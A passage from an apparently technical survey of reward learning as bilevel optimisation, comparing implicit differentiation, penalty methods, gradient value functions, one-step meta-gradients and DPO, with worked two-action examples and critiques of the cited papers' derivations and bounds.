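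Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, propose a specific regulariser, which they call agent preference. They first let the policy $\pi$ and the reward vary separately, and require $\pi$ to earn at least as much learned reward as the best policy $\pi^*$. Then they replace the requirement with a penalty, so that the aim is to maximise the likelihood of the labels plus $\lambda\,(V(\pi) - V(\pi^*))$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Finally, they assume that all rewards are non-negative and drop $V(\pi)$, which leaves a lower bound on that aim. Written as a loss, the result is

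$$L(x) + \lambda V(\pi^*).$$

By the envelope theorem, the gradient of the second part is $\lambda$ times the discounted sum of reward gradients along the agent's trajectory. The whole update therefore needs no second derivatives and no score of the trained policy, so it takes much less computation than PARL's.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the difference $V(\pi) - V(\pi^*)$ unchanged, but once $V(\pi)$ is dropped, it changes the loss. The shortened loss can therefore fall simply because the reward model lowers all of its rewards by the same amount. This alters neither the model's predictions about pairs of equal length nor the best policy in a task that never ends.

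The signs in the paper are also inconsistent. The regularised objective is written as a minimisation of the likelihood plus $\lambda$ times the return $V$, so the likelihood is missing its minus sign. The accompanying text says that the regulariser favours rewards under which the current policy earns a higher return, which would keep the new reward close to the old one, but minimising $+\lambda V$ favours rewards under which the policy earns a lower return.

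In the two-action example, the sign determines whether the fit converges. The pairs come from the current policy, and the fit uses the direct term and the regulariser, whose gradient is $0.01p$ at $\lambda = 0.01$. With the sign that follows from the derivation, the fit settles at $x \approx 2.44$ instead of the true gap of 4. With the sign that the text describes, no finite $x$ balances the two terms, and $x$ grows without limit.

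In experiments on walking and running robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, again with simulated judges, *REBEL* reports higher true returns than PEBBLE with or without SURF. The curves average three runs, and it is unclear from the printed formulas which sign the experiments used. Mildly favouring lower rewards could well help in practice, much as a weight penalty does, but that would differ from the paper's explanation, which is that the method corrects for distribution shift.

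### A separate outer utility

The policy-response term is much better justified when the outer objective measures something people want for its own sake. PARL's appendix gives several examples. In one, a designer chooses where to put a workbench, a robot arm learns to carry parts to it, and the designer wants the arm to use as little energy as possible. In another, a government sets taxes on income and goods, households respond by changing how much they work and buy, and the government wants to raise social welfare. The reward parameters matter in these problems because of the behaviour they produce, so a gradient without the response would leave out the effect that the designer or the government cares about. Yang and colleagues' reward shaping is another problem of this kind, where the outer utility is the return on the original task.

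Preference learning can take the same form if the outer objective measures how good the agent's runs are instead of how predictable the answers are. For example, people could compare each run of the trained agent with a run from a fixed reference policy, and the engineer could maximise the share of comparisons that the agent wins. If the reference policy in the two-action example picks a and b equally often, the agent wins with probability $0.259 + 0.482p$. This probability rises with $p$, so making the comparisons easy to predict doesn't help unless the agent also improves.

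But a win rate doesn't determine the size of the reward. The agent wins 73.2% of the time at $x = 4$ and approaches 74.1% as $x$ grows, so gradient ascent keeps increasing $x$ and doesn't stop at the true gap. An engineer who also wants to know how strongly people prefer a to b can fit $x$ with the direct term alone, on pairs varied enough to include both actions, and test the trained agent separately by its win rate.

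## Other ways to compute the policy's response

The full gradient of any outer objective depends on how the trained policy changes when the reward changes. The closed-form derivative gives this change for an agent that has finished training and whose policy class contains the soft-optimal policy. Neural network agents often meet neither condition, so researchers have looked for other ways to compute or approximate the derivative.

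In training, the agent maximises $J(\theta, x)$, its expected return under $r_x$ plus any entropy bonus. The designer's objective is $F(x, \theta)$, so the designer wants to raise $F(x, \theta^*(x))$, where $\theta^*(x)$ is the policy that training reaches. The single-choice example is a convenient test. At $\tau = 1$, the trained policy has $\theta^* = x$, so $d\theta^*/dx = 1$. If the designer's utility is 1 for a and 0 for b, the hypergradient at $x = 1$ is $p(1-p) = 0.197$.

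### Implicit differentiation

Chakraborty and colleagues start from the fact that training ends where the policy gradient is zero, $\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*(x), x) = 0$. This holds at every $x$, so the left-hand side has zero derivative with respect to $x$. The chain rule gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} + M = 0, \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = -H^{-1}M,$$

where $H = \nabla^2_\theta J$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in the policy parameters, and $M$ is the mixed derivative, taken once in $\theta$ and once in $x$. The full gradient of the designer's objective is then $\nabla_x F - M^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta F$.

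The mixed derivative is the easy part. The policy gradient is an average of scores times action values, and with the policy frozen, the action values are linear in the reward. Differentiating in $x$ therefore puts $\nabla_x r_x$ in place of $r_x$, and the entropy bonus drops out because it doesn't contain $x$:

$$M = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^{\nabla r}(s_t, a_t)^\top\Big].$$

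This is an ordinary policy gradient with the reward's gradient in place of the reward, so an engineer can estimate it from the same runs. In the single-choice example, it equals $p(1-p)$.

The Hessian takes more care. Differentiating $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$ a second time gives $\nabla^2 p_\theta = p_\theta\,(\nabla^2 \log p_\theta + \nabla \log p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta^\top)$. Let $S_h = \sum_{j \le h} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$ be the summed scores up to step $h$. The Hessian of the expected return is

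$$\nabla_\theta^2\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h r_x(s_h, a_h) \Big(\sum_{j \le h} \nabla^2_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j) + S_h S_h^\top\Big)\Big].$$

The formula in the main text of PARL includes the second derivatives of the log-probabilities but mistakenly omits the product of scores, $S_h S_h^\top$. Software that differentiates the usual policy gradient loss twice omits the same term because it treats the sampled actions as constants.

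If every action earns the same reward, the two parts cancel, as they should, since no policy is then better than another. Without the product of scores, the answer depends on an arbitrary constant in the reward. In the example at $x = 1$, the true second derivative of the expected reward is $-0.091$, but the printed formula gives $-0.144$. The entropy bonus adds $-0.106$ to each, so the estimate of $d\theta^*/dx$ is 0.79 instead of 1. Adding 10 to both rewards, which doesn't change the agent's behaviour, lowers the estimate to 0.09, and subtracting 2 from both gives $-1.37$, which has the wrong sign.

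With an entropy bonus and a policy class that contains the soft-optimal policy, the correct Hessian simplifies. Every action's entropy-adjusted advantage is zero at the optimum, so only the change in that advantage matters, and to first order this is $-\tau$ times the score. Hence

$$H = -\tau\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)^\top\Big],$$

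which is $-\tau p(1-p)$ in the example. The product $-H^{-1}M$ is now a least-squares regression. It finds the combination of scores that best matches $A^{\nabla r}/\tau$. When the match is exact, implicit differentiation returns the closed-form derivative.

For a network with $n$ weights, $H$ has $n^2$ entries. Saxena and colleagues work this out for policy networks with about 2.6 million weights each. The Hessian would have about $7 \times 10^{12}$ entries, some 27 terabytes at four bytes each, and their graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory. Nobody needs to store the matrix, though. An engineer can solve $Hv = \nabla_\theta F$ for the single vector $v$ using only products of $H$ with vectors, each of which costs a few times as much as a gradient. One such method adds up the series

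$$-H^{-1}M = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I + \alpha H)^k M$$

with a small enough step $\alpha$. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, one term recovers 20% of the true response, five terms 67% and ten terms 89%. So the cost is real, but the storage figure overstates it.

The assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Chakraborty and colleagues assume a unique best $\theta$ and a Hessian with no eigenvalue near zero, and they say that uniqueness requires a tabular or softmax policy. But the usual softmax policy, which computes probabilities from one adjustable number per action, has no unique best $\theta$. Adding 1 to all of the numbers leaves every probability the same, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. Holding one of the numbers constant, or adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to $-H$, makes the matrix invertible.

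Their convergence theorem also assumes exact values of the gradient, the mixed derivative and the Hessian. The abstract calls the result a sample complexity bound, but the theorem bounds the number of rounds, not the number of samples.

Implicit gradients can exist even when the problem is not convex, because the implicit function theorem requires an invertible Hessian only at the solution. In the example, the objective curves upward for very negative $\theta$, but $d\theta^*/dx$ still exists at every $x$. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) therefore goes too far when it calls implicit gradients ill-defined for reinforcement learning on the grounds that the return is not a convex problem.

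### Penalties for a suboptimal policy

Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating $\theta^*(x)$ altogether. They let $x$ and $\theta$ vary separately and subtract a penalty for the return that the policy fails to collect. Written as a maximisation, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x, \theta}\; F(x,\theta) - \lambda\Big[\max_{\theta'} J(\theta', x) - J(\theta, x)\Big].$$

The bracket is zero if $\theta$ is optimal for $r_x$ and positive otherwise. A large $\lambda$ therefore forces the policy close to the one that training on $r_x$ would give. The gradient in $\theta$ is $\nabla_\theta F + \lambda \nabla_\theta J$, an ordinary policy gradient. For the gradient in $x$, the envelope theorem removes any derivative of the inner maximum's policy:

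$$\nabla_x F + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_x r_x\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_x r_x\Big]\Big).$$

This method needs no second derivatives, but the engineer has to maintain two policies. One is optimal for $r_x$, and the other is shifted slightly towards the designer's objective.

The penalty method uses the difference between two policies to estimate how one policy responds to $x$. To see why this works, suppose the designer's objective is a utility $u$. For a fixed $x$, the best $\theta$ in the penalised problem maximises $J + F/\lambda$, so it is the policy trained on $r_x + u/\lambda$. Now consider the optimal value of training on $r_x + su$, as a function of $x$ and $s$. By the envelope theorem, its derivative in $s$ is the utility the agent collects, and its derivative in $x$ is the total reward gradient the agent collects. Since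 the order of differentiation doesn't matter, the effect of $x$ on the collected utility equals the effect of $s$ on the collected reward gradient. The penalty method estimates the latter by a finite difference between $s = 1/\lambda$ and $s = 0$.

In the single-choice example at $\tau = 1$, the two policies pick a with probabilities $\sigma(x + 1/\lambda)$ and $\sigma(x)$, and the gradient is $\lambda[\sigma(x + 1/\lambda) - \sigma(x)]$. Suppose the engineer estimates each probability from 1,000 independent runs at $x = 1$, where the true gradient is 0.197:

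| $\lambda$ | Average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | −0.047 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.192 | −0.005 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 0.196 | −0.0005 | 1.98 |

A larger $\lambda$ removes the bias but multiplies the noise. The total error is smallest near $\lambda = 1.6$, where it is still about a fifth of the gradient. The engineer needs roughly 16 times as many runs to halve the error, compared with four times as many for an unbiased estimate.

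Gaur and colleagues analysed a penalty method of this kind in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025). As Saxena and colleagues describe it, the method has a parameter $\sigma$ that plays the role of $1/\lambda$. The squared error contains a bias of order $\sigma^2$ and sampling noise of order $1/(\sigma^2 B)$ for $B$ samples per round. Getting both below $\epsilon$ requires $\sigma^2$ of about $\epsilon$ and $B$ of about $\epsilon^{-2}$. With about $\epsilon^{-1}$ rounds, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples in total.

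Shen and colleagues also propose a second penalty, based on the Bellman equation. It uses the optimal policy's action values to measure how much worse the current policy's choices are in each state, then averages over the starting states. With an entropy bonus, both penalties are averages of $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi^*$. The value penalty weights states by how often $\pi_\theta$ visits them, while the Bellman penalty weights them by the starting distribution, which must therefore include every state.

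Their theorems require $\lambda$ of order $1/\delta$ for the value version, but only $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ for the Bellman version, to keep the penalty below $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and constants of 1, these are 10,000 and 100. Both are worst-case values. In the single-choice example, the two penalties coincide, and $\lambda = 10$ already reduces the gap to about 0.001. Even without sampling noise, a large $\lambda$ slows optimization because it makes the objective steeper, which requires smaller steps. The number of iterations grows in proportion to $\lambda/\epsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors.

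The algorithm has to find a nearly optimal policy for the current reward in every round. The analysis assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that all optimal policies for a given reward have the same derivative of value with respect to $x$. An entropy bonus guarantees the second assumption for tabular policies by making the optimal policy unique.

### Gradient value functions for limited policies

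Saxena and colleagues return to the formula for soft-optimal policies and ask what remains of it if the policy network can't represent such a policy. Let $\pi^B$ be the Boltzmann policy, which chooses actions in proportion to $\exp(Q^\pi/\tau)$, where $Q^\pi$ is the action value of the network's own policy $\pi$. If the network could represent $\pi^B$, training would make the two equal. Otherwise they differ, and

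$$V^\pi(s) = V^{B}(s) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^B(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad V^B(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q^\pi(s,a)/\tau\big).$$

The gradient of $\log \pi^B$ involves $\nabla_x V^B$, but $\nabla_x Q^\pi$ depends on $\nabla_x V^\pi$ at the next state. The divergence term makes these two value gradients differ, so there is no longer a closed recursion to solve.

Their method restores the recursion by ignoring that term. It learns discounted sums of reward gradients under the agent's own policy, with $U(s)$ starting from a state and $W(s,a)$ from a state and first action. It then replaces $A^{\nabla r}$ in the hypergradient with $W - U$. The method needs no Hessian or penalty weight, but it introduces two new errors. The average difference between the log-probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi^B$ is at most $\epsilon_{kl}$, and the average difference between the gradients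 of those log-probabilities in $x$ is at most $\epsilon_{fd}$.

A policy can be close to the Boltzmann policy and still respond to the reward quite differently. Suppose the agent's software makes it pick each action at least 10% of the time. At $x = 3$ and $\tau = 1$, the soft-optimal probability of a is 95%, but the agent picks a only 90% of the time. A small change in $x$ doesn't change this, so the true hypergradient for the utility of picking a is zero. But $W - U$ is 0.1 for a and $-0.9$ for b, so the estimate is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Saxena and colleagues' bound on the gradient error accounts for such cases with the term $\epsilon_{fd}$, but multiplies it by a large factor. In the settings of their experiments, with pairs of 50-step segments, rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is about two million. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound guarantees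 little unless the policy class is almost perfect.

The main theoretical claim is that the method needs a number of samples of order $\epsilon^{-2}$ to bring the average squared gradient below $\epsilon$, up to a floor. The method has no bias that shrinks only as the noise grows, so $B$ can be of order $\epsilon^{-1}$. The number of rounds is also of order $\epsilon^{-1}$, and run lengths and inner training steps grow only logarithmically. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is 10,000 samples, compared with a million for the penalty method of Gaur and colleagues and ten million for the tabular method of Yang and colleagues, which scales as $\epsilon^{-3.5}$. The floor depends on $\epsilon_{kl}$, $\epsilon_{fd}$ and the error in the learned action values, and more samples can't lower it.

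The bounds being compared were proven under different assumptions. Gaur and colleagues assume that the outer objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least some positive constant times the gap between the current and best values, so the objective has no flat regions away from the optimum. Saxena and colleagues assume this condition only for the agent's training. Even the single-choice example satisfies it only if $\theta$ is bounded. If $\theta$ can go down to $-10$, the constant is about $10^{-7}$ at $x = 1$, so the guaranteed speed of training is low.

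They also say that one of their contributions is removing the requirement of a unique inner solution. But their proof sketch bounds the distance to one selected solution using a growth condition that they define for functions with a unique minimiser. If training could end at several equally good settings of the weights, the proof would still need to show that training ends near the selected one.

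An appendix reports tests of the method on two simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. A program supplied 500 preference labels per run, always choosing the segment with the higher true return. Over 500,000 steps and five random seeds, the agents earned more true reward on both tasks than agents trained with the method of Gaur and colleagues. The appendix shows learning curves but no table of final scores, and it does not compare the method with the alternating procedure or with training on the true reward.

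It is also unclear how much the policy-response term contributed. The settings include a parameter specific to the new method, $\tau = 100$, which multiplies that term by 0.01. The formula requires pairs drawn at random from the current policy, but the system chose pairs on which its reward networks disagreed. It also collected about 20 new pairs at a time and trained on batches of 128, so most of each batch presumably came from older policies. The settings don't list networks for $U$ and $W$, each of which would need one output per reward parameter, or about 130,000 outputs for each reward network. The experiments may have used discounted sums from recorded runs instead.

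### Differentiating the agent's own computation

Every method so far assumes that training has finished or nearly finished. An alternative is to differentiate through the steps an actual agent takes to turn rewards into actions, however limited the agent is.

In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, did this for agents that plan. Before every action, such an agent looks $d$ steps ahead with a model $T$ of the environment:

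$$Q_d(s,a) = r_x(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q_{d-1}(s',b), \qquad Q_0 = r_x.$$

It then picks an action in proportion to $\exp(Q_d/\tau)$. Except at ties, a small change in $x$ doesn't alter which action achieves the maximum, so the derivative follows the same recursion:

$$\nabla_x Q_d(s,a) = \nabla_x r_x(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_x Q_{d-1}(s', b^*),$$

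where $b^*$ is the best action in $s'$. The score of the agent's policy $\mu$ is

$$\nabla_x \log \mu(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\nabla_x Q_d(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, \nabla_x Q_d(s,b)\Big].$$

An ordinary policy gradient method can then increase the designer's reward by adjusting only $x$. At depth zero there is no planning, and the agent uses $r_x$ directly as its preferences over actions, so the method reduces to a standard policy gradient algorithm.

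The derivative accounts for the agent's limited planning. Suppose action a earns nothing now but leads to a reward of $x$ on the next step. An agent with $d = 0$ ignores that reward, so the formula correctly gives a zero derivative with respect to $x$. To get this agent to choose a, the designer would have to reward a itself. Sorg and colleagues argue that this is why designers may want to give a limited agent a reward that differs from their own. They prove that a reward with a separate entry for each observation and action can make up for any error in the agent's model. For any desired action scores $C(s,a)$, the reward $C(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_b C(s',b)$ makes planning to unlimited depth return exactly $C$.

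They tested this in a small grid world where a bird looks for worms in three corridors. A worm is never more than six steps away, so adapting the reward didn't help an agent that planned six steps ahead. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead ate more worms with adapted rewards than with the designer's reward. When the model wrongly left out the walls between the corridors, learning took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. Agents at all planning depths still eventually reached the best possible result. The researchers tuned the step sizes separately for each depth.

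Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, applied the idea to agents that learn instead of plan. The agent trains on the task's own reward plus a learned bonus, which they call an intrinsic reward. After one training step,

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x),$$

the question is how $x$ affected the task return $F(\theta')$. The old $\theta$ doesn't depend on $x$ in this calculation, so $d\theta'/dx = \alpha M$, and the chain rule gives

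$$\nabla_x F(\theta') = \alpha\, M^\top \nabla_\theta F(\theta').$$

This is a product of two policy gradients, one with $\nabla_x r_x$ as the reward and the other with the task reward. A component of $x$ increases if rewarding it moves $\theta$ in a direction that improves the task return. Compared with implicit differentiation, the step size $\alpha$ replaces $-H^{-1}$, and at a trained policy it is the first term of the series for that inverse. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old policy's runs for both factors and reweight them by how probable the new policy makes each action.

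They added the method to a standard learner and tested it on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per setting. It beat the unmodified learner on all 15 games, and by more than 10% of a human-based score on nine. But they tried 24 combinations of settings and plotted the best results, while the unmodified learner kept its default settings. Their test on five simulated robots is fairer because it used the same settings for every robot. The task reward arrived only once every 20 steps, and the learned bonus improved results on four robots but worsened them on the fifth, the four-legged Ant. On three of the five, agents trained on the learned bonus alone did about as well as agents trained on both rewards. The outer update used the task reward in all of these experiments, so no human judgments were involved.

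### What one step misses

In the single-choice example with the agent fully trained at $x = 1$, one step of size 1 gives $\alpha\, p(1-p) \cdot p(1-p) = 0.039$, a fifth of the true hypergradient. A larger outer step would correct this if there were only one reward parameter, but with several, the gradient's components are also in the wrong proportions. Suppose the agent faces two separate such choices, with reward parameters at 0 and 3. The true gradients are 0.25 and 0.045, a ratio of about 5.5. The one-step gradients have a ratio of about 31, because the step hardly changes a policy that is already nearly certain.

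The one-step gradient can also have the wrong sign. Suppose that in the first state, action b ends the run with utility 0.1, while action a leads to a second state where c has utility 1 and d has utility 0. The agent trains on this utility plus a bonus $x$ for picking a. It currently picks a with probability 0.5 and, in the second state, picks c with probability 0.05. Action a is then worth only 0.05 on average, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the one-step gradient in $x$ is about $-0.0003$, and the bonus goes down. A fully trained agent at $\tau = 1$ would pick c 73% of the time, making a worth 0.73, and the hypergradient at $x = 0$ is $+0.11$. The signs differ because the bonus helps by bringing the agent to the second state more often, where it can learn to pick c. That learning takes many updates, and the one-step gradient includes only the effect of the next update.

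Differentiating through more updates reduces this error but requires storing all of the intermediate steps. A one-step gradient, however, suits an agent that is still learning, because it doesn't rely on a finished policy that may be thousands of updates away.

### Preference labels on a Q-function

In 2022, Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net*, brought the one-step idea to preference data. Their agent learns a Q-function with parameters $w$ alongside its policy. On a copy of the Q-function, the algorithm makes a trial update towards the current reward:

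$$\hat w = w - \alpha \nabla_w \big(Q_w(s,a) - r_x(s,a) - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is a slowly changing estimate of the next state's value. It then tests the copy on the human labels. The predicted probability that a person prefers $\zeta_1$ is $\sigma(Q_{\hat w}(s_0^1, a_0^1) - Q_{\hat w}(s_0^2, a_0^2))$, which uses the first state and action of each segment. If $L$ is the cross-entropy of these predictions, the chain rule gives

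$$\nabla_x L(\hat w) = 2\alpha\,\big[\nabla_{\hat w} L(\hat w) \cdot \nabla_w Q_w(s,a)\big]\, \nabla_x r_x(s,a).$$

The bracket measures whether raising the Q-function at $(s,a)$ would make the predictions worse. If it would, the algorithm lowers the reward there. After updating $x$, the algorithm discards the copy and trains the real Q-function and policy on the new reward.

The labelled pairs stay fixed during this calculation, so the reward can't lower the loss by changing which pairs come up, and the pull towards easy comparisons in PARL's objective doesn't arise. But the Q-function can predict preferences poorly, because it estimates the average future return under the current policy, while the person judged what happened in the recording. Suppose two recordings of a walking robot begin in the same pose with the same action, and the robot later falls in one of them. The Q-function has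 to predict a 50% preference because both recordings give it the same input.

Even in the single-choice example, the trial update disturbs the reward fit while the Q-function is still converging. Suppose that 73.1% of people prefer a, so that $x = 1$ is correct, but the Q-function is still zero for both actions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a trial update on action a raises its value to 0.2, which predicts that 55% of people prefer a. The gradient in $x$ is $-0.036$, so gradient descent raises $x$ even though it is already correct. The error disappears once $Q(\text{a}) = x$.

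Liu and colleagues also keep the ordinary comparison loss on the reward, and they consider both losses necessary. They report better results than PEBBLE and SURF on simulated robots, with the clearest advantage when labels are scarce, which is when an extra use of each label should help most.

Their convergence theorem is weaker than it looks. It bounds the smallest expected squared gradient over $T$ rounds by a term of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. But it also sets the trial step size $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/T$, and the gradient in $x$ contains $\alpha$ as a factor. So if the Q-function's own derivatives are bounded, the squared gradient shrinks like $1/T^2$ even if $x$ never changes.

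### Stationary points and the human's reward

Elsewhere in this literature, a small gradient at least gives some information about the outer objective, but it doesn't show that the learned reward is the human's. On PARL's preference loss with a true gap of 4, exact implicit differentiation, a penalty with a very large $\lambda$ and accurately learned gradient value functions all estimate the same gradient, so from a reasonable starting point they all lead to $x \approx 1.19$. Reducing the number of samples from $\epsilon^{-3}$ to $\epsilon^{-2}$ gets the engineer to the same point sooner. To find out whether a method has recovered a person's reward, one has to compare the learned reward with that person's judgments on pairs that the method didn't choose.

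| Route | What it differentiates | Main assumptions | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation (Chakraborty and colleagues) | The condition that the trained agent's policy gradient is zero | Unique inner solution, invertible Hessian, exact derivatives | Average squared gradient shrinks as $1/T$ over $T$ rounds |
| Penalty (Shen and colleagues) | One joint objective that penalises a suboptimal policy | Finite states and actions, smooth penalty, a near-optimal policy in each round | Approach to a stationary point of the penalised problem, which approximates the original if $\lambda$ is large |
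| Gradient value functions (Saxena and colleagues) | The soft-optimal formula, applied to a policy close to it | Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on training, isolated inner solution, small $\epsilon_{kl}$ and $\epsilon_{fd}$ | Average squared gradient below $\epsilon$ plus a fixed floor, with about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples |
| Planning steps (Sorg and colleagues) | The agent's look-ahead recursion | A model to plan with, no ties between actions, long-run behaviour independent of the start | Convergence to a stable point of an approximate gradient |
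| One policy update (Zheng and colleagues) | The agent's next training step | Task reward available to the outer update, and a next step that indicates long-run benefit | No convergence theorem |
| One trial Q-function update (Liu and colleagues) | The next step of a copied Q-function | Smooth losses, bounded gradients, trial steps that shrink with $T$ | A small gradient, which the shrinking trial step largely produces by itself |

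## When the policy itself defines the reward

The methods so far keep the reward and the policy separate, so they have to calculate how one responds to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by defining the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, using a formula that makes the policy already optimal for that reward. Fitting the reward to comparisons therefore also trains the policy.

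### From the reward to the policy and back

A language model receives a prompt $s$ and writes a response $y$. As before, the aim is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(s,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The argument for the soft-optimal policy works here too. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(s)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from $\pi$ to

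$$\pi_r(y \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{r(s,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{r(s,y)/\beta},$$

so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. Nobody can compute $Z(s)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(s,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

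The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the $Z(s)$ terms cancel. This leaves the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(s,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\big)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

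Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts the implicit reward into the usual comparison loss. The predicted preference for $y_1$ is $P_\theta = \sigma(\hat r_\theta(s,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(s,y_2))$. Since $\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta = \beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the familiar gradient, prediction error times difference in reward gradients, becomes

$$\nabla_\theta L = \beta \sum (P_\theta - \mu)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid s)\big].$$

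The bracket is a difference of two score functions. If the person preferred $y_1$, gradient descent raises its probability relative to $y_2$, with a larger step if the implicit reward is higher for $y_2$. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

If the reference policy in the two-action example picks a and b equally often, the implicit reward gap is $\beta\theta$. At $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, a vote for a gives the gradient $-0.269$, the same as the reward gradient at $x = 1$, because $\theta$ and $x$ are the same number. The earlier formula for the trained policy's score takes the advantage computed from the reward's gradient and divides it by $\beta$. Scores average to zero, so that advantage is $\beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ here, and the formula correctly gives the policy's own score.

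DPO has no inner problem to solve, and with recorded pairs it has no policy-response term either. If people prefer a to b with log-odds of 4, DPO trained on comparisons of the two at $\beta = 1$ settles at $\theta = 4$, whereas PARL's objective led to 1.19. Online DPO collects new pairs from the current policy but normally treats them as constants when differentiating, so its gradient contains only the direct term and 4 is still a stable point. Differentiating through the sampling as well would bring back the policy-response term, which favours easy comparisons.

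### Term by term against a policy gradient

The policy gradient of the penalised objective is the average of $(r - \hat r_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses. To compare it with a loss on pairs, draw two responses independently and write $\Delta$ for the difference between them. Feng and colleagues show that, with $r$ as the true reward,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta r - \Delta \hat r_\theta)\;\Delta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big],$$

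while the expected DPO step, if people follow the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta \hat r_\theta))\;\Delta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

| | Policy gradient on a reward | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | New samples from the current policy | Recorded pairs, often from the reference policy |
| Weight on each pair | True or learned reward gap minus implicit gap, without a fixed limit | Observed minus predicted preference, between −1 and 1 |
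| Direction | Difference of scores | Difference of scores |
| What it increases | Expected reward minus the drift penalty | Likelihood of people's answers |

Both weights are zero when the implicit gap equals the true one, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. At $\theta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, raising the true gap from 4 to 8 doubles the policy gradient from 1 to 2. The DPO step for a pair of different actions rises only from 0.482 to 0.500, because people already chose $a$ 98% of the time when the gap was 4.

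Unlike DPO, the policy gradient also needs a baseline to reduce its variance. Rafailov and colleagues point out that $\beta \log Z(s)$ is the natural choice because it is the soft value of the prompt, but that it is hard to estimate.

In the DPO paper's own experiments, on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did better than PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. These 2023 results showed that such a simple method could compete, but they didn't settle how it would compare with well-tuned reinforcement learning on larger models.

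### When the two routes reach the same policy

Two-stage training fits a reward model and then trains the policy on it. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that this method and DPO have the same optimum if the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy can represent the best policy, and both have unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

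*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version of this equivalence. If the reward class contains exactly the rewards that the policy class can express, fitting a reward and then a policy gives the same maximum-likelihood solutions as fitting the policy directly. This holds for any dataset, however small or unrepresentative. With a reference policy, the theorem also requires the policy class to contain the unrestricted optimum.

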